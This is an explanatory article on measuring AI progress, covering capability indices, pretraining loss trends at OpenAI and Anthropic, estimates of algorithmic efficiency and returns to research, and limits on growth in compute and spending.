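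chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 1, a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and another to 88 per cent. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one place the two on the same scale, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark has become too easy.

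The units are arbitrary. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has exactly 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) has exactly 150. A step from 150 to 160 is the same size as a step from 130 to 140 in "ability" as the formula defines it, but it may not be as large an advance in any other sense.

The highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162 in June 2026. The 90 per cent interval for that score is 159 to 166, so gaps of a point or two between models mean little.

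Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. A trend of 14 points a year from the first reasoning models would have reached only about 167 by then. In a late November post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov cites a steeper Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year, which probably reflects the newer scores.

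Progress has clearly sped up since 2023, but it isn't necessarily still accelerating. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. For three of the measures, including the ECI, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so the results don't rule out continuing acceleration.

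The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

The frontier trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the online forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models improved at their old pace until late 2025, then improved about twice as fast and took the lead. Epoch AI's table fits this description. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. nostalgebraist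 suspects that both companies sped up because of large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, each company sped up once, and the record contains no sign of a second speed-up.

### How well models predict text

Pretraining loss measures progress without benchmarks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a language model. It teaches the model to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it wasn't trained on.

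At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of ½ and ⅛, the geometric mean is ¼, the same as the chance of picking the right token at random from four options. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, and its loss is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39, which is why people also call loss "log-perplexity". Loss can't fall to zero on real text, because some of what comes next is unpredictable even in principle.

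In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that loss, a simple measure of how well a model predicts, is the key to the whole field. He describes the field's various techniques as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. Pachocki wants companies to use loss in shared safety limits, so on 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

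OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own private code. This avoids an old problem with public test data, which may already be in a model's training material. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model of that name, quotes OpenAI staff who had earlier called their codebase "a very good held out" test because they know it isn't available outside the company.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models in the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the slower rate raises the average probability of the right token by about 2 per cent a year and the faster one by about 17 per cent. The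 fitted line falls further in the nine months after the break than in the four years before it.

The exact ratio is uncertain. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), reports that OpenAI concedes its test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

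The company also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer merges two tokens into one, the model has to make both predictions in a single step, so loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. An uncorrected change would hide some progress in 2024 and make the 2026 fall look more exceptional, but it couldn't produce that fall by itself.

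Other critics object that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov calculated the loss of 19 models with published weights on web text, code and miscellaneous material, and found that the three sets of results correlated strongly. This weakens the objection, although none of the 19 models belongs to OpenAI's series.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. Its loss also falls over time. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, the fall also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less distinctly than OpenAI's. The levels can't be compared because the two companies used different test data, but the curves do differ informatively in shape, since OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

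### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

One possible cause is that AI systems now do part of the research. In a separate assessment of Anthropic, METR attributes most of a speed-up there to AI, though without decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). This explanation fits OpenAI's curve less well, because the break came before the period when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he expects this burst as early as 2027, though AI may already have helped somewhat in 2026.

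More compute could also explain the break, but only if OpenAI's pretraining runs had hardly been growing before it. Larger training runs lower loss fairly predictably, but each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the last, so steady growth in compute should flatten the curve. If a company had been tripling its pretraining compute every year, making loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone would require multiplying compute by 3⁷, or about 2,200, every year, even without diminishing returns.

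The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, regards it as common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. gw believes that OpenAI kept finding research improvements and acquiring chips during that time, but that neither could lower the loss of a released model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the code name of a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for a larger run on its spare chips.

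On this account, ordinary human work produced the break, and the sevenfold figure comes from comparing an unusually bad period with an unusually good one. Averaged over the whole series, the fitted loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the rate before the break. gw doesn't claim to know that this account is true, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to improve on.

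Anthropic's curve partly supports gw's explanation. A company that never stalled should have less delayed progress to release, and Anthropic's loss did fall more steadily. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so something common to both companies may have contributed too. If delayed work explains the faster fall, the curve should flatten in 2027 once that work is used up, whereas it should stay steep or get steeper if AI is doing more of the research each year.

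### Why the capability indices didn't break

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index shows a break in early 2026, though a sevenfold change in one measure of progress ought to affect the others. The METR Capability Index is part of METR's November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Before 2026, the mismatch was reversed, with scores rising even though loss barely fell. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 153. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored about 20 points higher.

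Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Techkoll quotes him as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss.

A METR research note of 5 December 2026 proposes an explanation for the mismatch, according to Techkoll. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which loss measures, and in how much they gain from producing many tokens, as when a reasoning model works through a problem over several pages. Both indices let models produce as many tokens as are useful, so both kinds of progress raise the scores. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from longer reasoning until 2025 and mainly from better prediction afterwards, its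 scores could have risen steadily throughout.

METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less strictly than its reports. Its weak point is that it requires a coincidence, with one source of progress slowing at about the time the other sped up. A company might cause this by moving staff and chips from one to the other. It is also possible that better pretraining takes some months to affect the index and that the high scores of November 2026 are its first sign, but a few models aren't enough to establish a new trend.

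Ivanov roughly estimated how much AI progress is not reflected in loss. Using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with published weights gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress happened outside pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the exact share carries over to the leading companies. Still, an efficiency measure based only on loss will leave out a large part of recent progress.

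### Efficiency as a remainder

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it as the part of an improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Economists calculate total factor productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

Suppose that with last year's methods, each tripling of training compute raised a model's score by 4 points. This year's model used three times as much compute as last year's and scored 10 points higher. With the old methods, a 10-point gain would have needed two and a half triplings, or about 16 times the compute. This year's model needed only three times as much, so the new methods are about five times as efficient.

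Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, which carries its researchers' personal views, describes two ways to do this with real models. The simpler is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute in each year, and draw a line through them. The other is to write an equation that relates capability to compute and time, then fit it to many models at once.

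*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied an equation of this kind to more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. It also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did. A threefold yearly gain was the standard figure for several years.

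The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is now that better methods make training about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers all training, including the stages after pretraining, which older estimates mostly left out. Published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and fitting trend lines to only a few models has produced absurd figures such as 30,000 times a year.

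These estimates are uncertain partly because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used. The equations also rely on doubtful assumptions. One is that all companies at a given date are equally skilled, and correcting it might yield a rate of progress as much as nine times slower than one published estimate. If developers also tailor their models to well-known benchmarks, scores overstate the improvement. Epoch AI still finds a fast rate credible, because quite different methods all produce estimates of several times a year. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after training with the same compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

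Cunningham and colleagues found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold, or about 2.5 times a year. That figure is easier to interpret because the target is fixed. But GPT-2 is very small by today's standards, and its size affects the result.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The estimates by Ho and colleagues imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

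They then trained two kinds of model over a range of sizes. The LSTM, an older design, works through a text one token after another. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models, handles the tokens of a passage in parallel. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Epoch AI calculates that a simple extension of the curves to 10²³ operations, about the size of the largest runs in the data, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

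Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate of the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 is about 7,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Most of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which followed the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Most of the other innovations helped a little at every scale.

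If that is right, much of the measured progress since 2017 came from using the transformer in larger and larger runs, and its efficiency gain grew every year even when nobody invented anything. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a technique in which a model uses only part of its network for each token. The technique might save 10 per cent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 75 per cent in a run of 10²⁵. Someone who measured the saving after compute had grown rapidly would credit research with a gain that depended on the larger runs.

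The efficiency gain from new methods therefore depends on the scale of training. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, a company compares its methods of 2025 and 2026. At the scale of the 2026 model, the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3. At the smaller scale of the 2025 model, they cut it by a factor of only 2.5. The second figure is a better guide to what research would achieve if training runs didn't grow, which matters when AI systems do the research with a fixed stock of chips.

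The evidence for this account is thin at the scales that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷, so the figure for 10²³ extends the curves by a factor of at least 100,000. The curves diverge for tiny models, but they may not keep diverging at the same rate for larger ones. The experiments also left out improvements in data and in later training. Epoch AI notes that scale can't explain why models have improved in the past year or so without much growth in training compute.

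### Better data

If efficiency rose tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which aren't very different. It thinks most of the gain probably came from better training data, an argument it credits to the researcher Beren Millidge.

Developers trained early language models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add synthetic data, which is text written by other models for training. They also spend heavily on data from suppliers such as Surge AI, which had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

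Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, shows how far data can reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps followers catch up much more than it helps leaders move ahead. Epoch AI also notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so data may not explain all of it.

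Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of newer training recipes from the effect of newer training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest has text from across the internet that a program had selected for its effect on performance. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't compare the models by loss because changing the training text changes which texts a model predicts well.

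At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so they multiply, making training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered, because much of it made large training runs possible. As models grow, calculations become unstable and chips run out of memory. Many of the best-known innovations solved such problems, so a test at one small scale captures little of their benefit.

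Data quality may also matter less in large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text. If developers filter a large model's data too strictly, they run out of text and have to repeat it many times, which can do more harm than including mediocre text. Patel and Han's experiment used one ten-thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to, so both studies may be right at their own scales. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data. If synthetic data can't add much to what people have written, better data, the largest source of gains in their experiment, would eventually stop producing new ones, because selection can only improve a fixed stock of text so far.

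| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a given loss | 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extended to 10²³ operations | 2012–2023 | 2.2 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute needed to match GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | About 2.5 times |
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores at 10¹⁹ operations | 2019–2025 | About 1.9 times |
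| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | Recent years | About 10 times (2 to 50) |

The first four estimates agree more closely than one would expect from their methods, while Epoch AI's is higher. A higher figure is reasonable because Epoch AI includes reinforcement learning, which the others leave out and which has produced much of the progress since 2024. How much higher it should be is mostly guesswork, because companies publish too little about the compute they use for later training.

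The choice affects how much progress we attribute to better methods. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency triples, better methods account for about 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, they account for 62 per cent. The return to research, r, is even more sensitive to the choice. For the same growth in research effort, r is two and a half times as high if efficiency grows tenfold a year as it is if efficiency grows 2.5-fold.

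## Does each advance in AI take more research than the last?

Each advance in AI does take more research than the last. AI companies' research effort has roughly tripled every year, while the yearly percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency has grown far more slowly, if at all. The same percentage improvement therefore takes about three times as much research as it did a year earlier. It is much less certain how much more research each doubling of efficiency takes than the one before, because that depends on the return to research, r, and estimates of r for AI and related software range from below 1 to about 4.

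### Staff, chips and experiments

No company publishes a full account of what goes into its research. Cunningham and colleagues have collected the partial figures that exist for three inputs: people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with the research.

Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. These totals include people who do no research, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. The computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months.

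AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. Theory seldom shows whether a new method will work, so researchers train trial models to find out. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, meaning training that didn't directly shape a public product, and the rest went to the final training runs of models it released. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, are similar.

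Running AI systems as research assistants is the newest research input and the one with the least data. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference", running models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grew that much must have started below 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on this input.

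### One growth rate for research effort

Cunningham and colleagues combine people and chips into one measure of research effort by weighting the growth rate of each input by its share of research spending. The justification is that a company trying to get the most progress for its money will shift spending between chips and people until an extra dollar achieves the same on either. At that point an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. If compute takes two-thirds of the budget, 1 per cent more compute raises research effort by two-thirds of a per cent. Companies may misjudge this, but their budgets still reflect what they believe each input is worth.

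An estimate from 2024 put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. Suppose that compute takes the other two-thirds, staff grow 2.5-fold a year and experimental compute grows as fast as the stock of chips. Research effort then grows each year by a factor of:

2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3.0

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that research effort triples each year. Uncertainty about staff growth makes little difference, since effort grows 2.8-fold a year if staff double annually and 3.2-fold if they triple.

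Coding agents could make a bigger difference. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out because agents probably still account for little spending, and because the efficiency estimate used in the paper dates from 2024, before agents were common. But even a small weight matters for something growing 100-fold in six months. If agents had a weight of 5 per cent and kept growing at that pace for a year, effort would grow about 4.5-fold instead of threefold. If efficiency still only tripled, r would fall from 1 to about 0.7.

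Another method would avoid the weights by subtracting the rise in input prices from the growth of total research spending. But companies haven't published enough about their spending over time, and no suitable price index exists, since the price of compute falls every year while salaries don't.

### Research productivity and the cost of a doubling

Because efficiency and effort both compound, the growth rates used to calculate r are the logarithms of their yearly growth factors. If both triple every year, r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

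In this case, research productivity falls by two-thirds each year. Efficiency improves by the same percentage every year, but each gain takes three times as much research effort as the year before, and 27 times as much after three years. If AI research effort triples every year, it grows 18-fold in less than three years, while chip research took 43 years to grow that much.

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's broader estimate, r rises to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Research productivity still falls to a third each year, because when progress is steady the fall depends only on how fast effort grows. What changes is how much progress the extra effort buys. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last:

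| Yearly growth in efficiency, if effort triples | r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 3.0 times |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 2.0 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.4 times |
| 50 times | 3.6 | 1.2 times |

By the same measure, each doubling of transistor numbers took about 1.15 times as much effort as the last, and each doubling of the US economy's productivity would take roughly six to nine times as much, depending on the wage used to measure effort. Most of the plausible range for AI lies between the figures for transistors and the economy.

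These figures assume steady progress, but AI progress may have sped up since 2024. If so, research productivity would have fallen less, but it would still have fallen. For example, if the yearly gain in efficiency rose from threefold to tenfold over two years while effort grew ninefold, the growth rate would have roughly doubled, but research productivity would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

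One possible reason for the fall is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, an online analysis of about 6,600 AI papers published up to 2023, found that papers had more authors and cited more works over time. Mathematics and economics show the same trends. This is weak evidence, because pressure to publish more might also lead researchers to co-author more papers, and citation habits change.

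### Direct estimates of the return to research

Dividing one growth rate by another gives the right answer only if both rates have become steady. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use the chess program Stockfish to show how wrong the answer can otherwise be. Stockfish is open source, so its records are unusually good. Its developers estimate how much each new version improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. They also know how much extra computing time raises the rating, so every improvement can be converted into an equivalent gain in efficiency. About 99 Elo points correspond to a doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the tests of proposed changes that contributors ran each day.

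Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so simple division gives an r of about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network. This gave an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that r, tests growing by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year. Stockfish was improving much faster, so the equation implies that its progress would slow even if the number of tests kept growing at the same rate.

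Language models' rapid progress may also be partly an early burst. If so, dividing growth rates overstates r for them too. Cunningham and colleagues defend the division as a reasonable benchmark because measured progress has been fairly smooth.

Erdil and colleagues had far less data for four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (which work out whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (which finds the best plan under given constraints). For each, they had one average rate of progress and a count of the people who had published on the subject. They estimated r using Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using evidence. Their starting range was centred on 1 and ran from about 0.03 to 37. A single observation narrowed this range a great deal, but it isn't enough to test whether the equation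 fits.

Some of those observations are rough. The figure for SAT solvers comes from a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for algorithms. Epoch AI, where all three worked, puts more weight on the chess result than on the other four because the chess data are the best, but Stockfish is much narrower than a language model.

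Ho and Parker Whitfill later made estimates that include language models. Using the number of published papers to measure effort, they got an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) made a newer estimate from the compute needed to run models instead of train them. The main evidence is how quickly that compute has fallen for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Combining this evidence with three estimates based on training gives efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times a year, so r is 1.07. This measure of effort leaves out compute for experiments. If total effort tripled each year, the same efficiency growth would give an r of 0.84.

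| Field | Estimate by | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
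| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Language models | Tadepalli | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

(The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95 per cent intervals, and the others are 90 per cent intervals.)

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, interprets much the same data more optimistically. They start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision but argue that it leaves out two kinds of progress. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency don't fully capture, might double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4. They lower this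 to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing, because some past progress probably depended on having more chips each year.

Each of these adjustments is the authors' judgement, and each could change r by a factor of about two, which is enough to move most of the central estimates in the table from one side of 1 to the other.

### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

In the simplest models, AI systems that do all the research can keep speeding up their own progress only if r is greater than 1. Most of the ranges above include 1. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily narrow them, because the measurements have serious faults.

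The biggest problem is that nobody knows what to count as research effort. Besides counting papers, Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on compute since late 2022. Staff had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year and spending on compute by about 3.7. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and efficiency triples every year, r is about 0.96, half the value they got from counting papers.

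Both measures leave out relevant work. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's "residual connections", which came largely from research on computer vision. The paper count also misses whatever companies keep secret. If secret work has grown faster than published work, total effort has grown faster than the number of papers, and the true r is lower than the estimate. Counting only what happens at OpenAI leaves out the academic work that its researchers build on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate of r.

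Counting researchers also assumes they are all equally productive and leaves out their equipment, which in AI has grown faster than the staff. An estimate based on authors alone therefore overstates r, because some of the progress came from running more and bigger experiments.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that growing compute also distorts the measure of progress, since some of the measured gains may have depended on larger training runs. Tadepalli illustrates how large this effect could be. Of the roughly 7,000-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues traced between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold came from methods that help equally at every scale. That is 9 per cent a year, which, divided by the growth in staff, gives an r of only about 0.1.

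This figure is surely too low for research on present-day computers. It excludes the gains from inventing the transformer, which depend on scale but are very large at the scale companies now use. It also compares efficiency gains from one period with staff growth from another. Still, the difference between 0.1 and 1 shows how much of the estimated return might disappear if training runs stopped growing. Forethought suggests this could happen because each increase in compute may have opened up easy discoveries that researchers couldn't have made on smaller machines. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and the easy discoveries there would run out.

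Staff, compute and efficiency have all grown together, which creates a further statistical problem. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not each number separately. In the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the US economy, Erdil and colleagues report a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and productivity, so 67 years of data contain only about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that measured effort had no influence on productivity. They could rule this out for Stockfish, because the number of tests varied more independently of the program's efficiency.

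So even a precise value of r would not tell us how quickly progress slows once effort stops growing, because that depends on β alone, as the earlier examples of frozen effort showed. Stockfish has a β of about 0.48. If language models had the same β, and effort froze while efficiency was tripling every year, the next hundredfold gain would take about 15 years. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for β runs from 0.2 to 4, which is consistent with anything from a mild slowdown to near-stagnation.

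Finally, most estimates assume that efficiency has grown at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have changed that rate. They also mostly measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI systems a company could use as researchers depends on the cost of running them. Tadepalli's estimate does use running costs, but it compares different periods, measuring staff growth mostly from late 2022 and the fall in running costs only from April 2024 to November 2025.

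### What experiments could settle

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. In an experiment, researchers can change one input while keeping the others fixed, which has hardly ever happened in the history of AI.

They first propose to measure how much progress comes from data, by training models with different combinations of methods and text. If most of the gain comes from better data, adding researchers to work on algorithms might achieve less than past trends suggest. Patel and Han have since run such an experiment, though only with small models.

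Their second proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many improvements each group finds. If the groups with small budgets found almost as many, progress would depend less on chips than the historical record suggests. A third experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can learn a lot from small runs.

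Ho and Whitfill don't expect any of this to end the dispute. Only a few companies can afford to test a method at the largest scale, because doing so takes as much compute as training a leading model. Jones's equation, which all these estimates rely on, was also designed for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year. Even if an experiment measured the equation's parameters accurately today, they might change if research effort grew a thousandfold.

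Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary the staff as well as the compute they assign to research teams. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI agents in place of extra staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both.

The last of those questions would give a direct estimate of λ, which historical data can't provide. If managers thought that doubling everything would make progress 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.6. If r is 1, β would also be about 0.6, and freezing research effort would slow progress less than if both exponents were 1. Managers' guesses are a poor substitute for a trial, but a company could collect them in an afternoon and publish them without revealing its methods.

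## Can spending, chips, power and data keep growing?

The inputs to AI research probably can't keep growing at their recent rates for another decade, and money may run short much sooner. Under Jones's equation, slower growth in these inputs delays progress but doesn't end it. People might also choose to slow down before a shortage forces them to, and in late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to propose doing so.

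### The trend in training compute

The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, as cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). At 4.5-fold a year, compute grows more than a billionfold in 14 years.

Some of the best models may already have fallen well below this trend. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These include some models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Many used considerably less, according to Anthropic's own statement. Outsiders usually estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023. If training compute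 had grown four- to fivefold a year from there, runs would have reached 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ operations by autumn 2026, at least 25 times McCandlish's figure.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms, but the word "most" in the statement allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, having used more.

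If leading models don't need enormous training runs, a limit on the size of those runs threatens progress less than the old trend suggests. But companies still need a growing stock of chips, because experiments take up most of their research compute.

### How long can spending grow?

A rough calculation shows how quickly this growth would use up the world's money. Suppose spending on AI computing starts at 1 per cent of world output, a little over $1 trillion a year, and each dollar buys 40 per cent more computing than the year before. For total computing capacity to keep growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, spending must grow 2.4-fold a year. Matching the 4.5-fold annual growth of compute in the largest training runs would require spending to grow 3.2-fold a year.

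| Yearly growth in spending, relative to world output | Reaches 5% of output | Reaches 25% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.0 years | 7.9 years | 11.4 years |
| 2.4 times | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 5.3 years |
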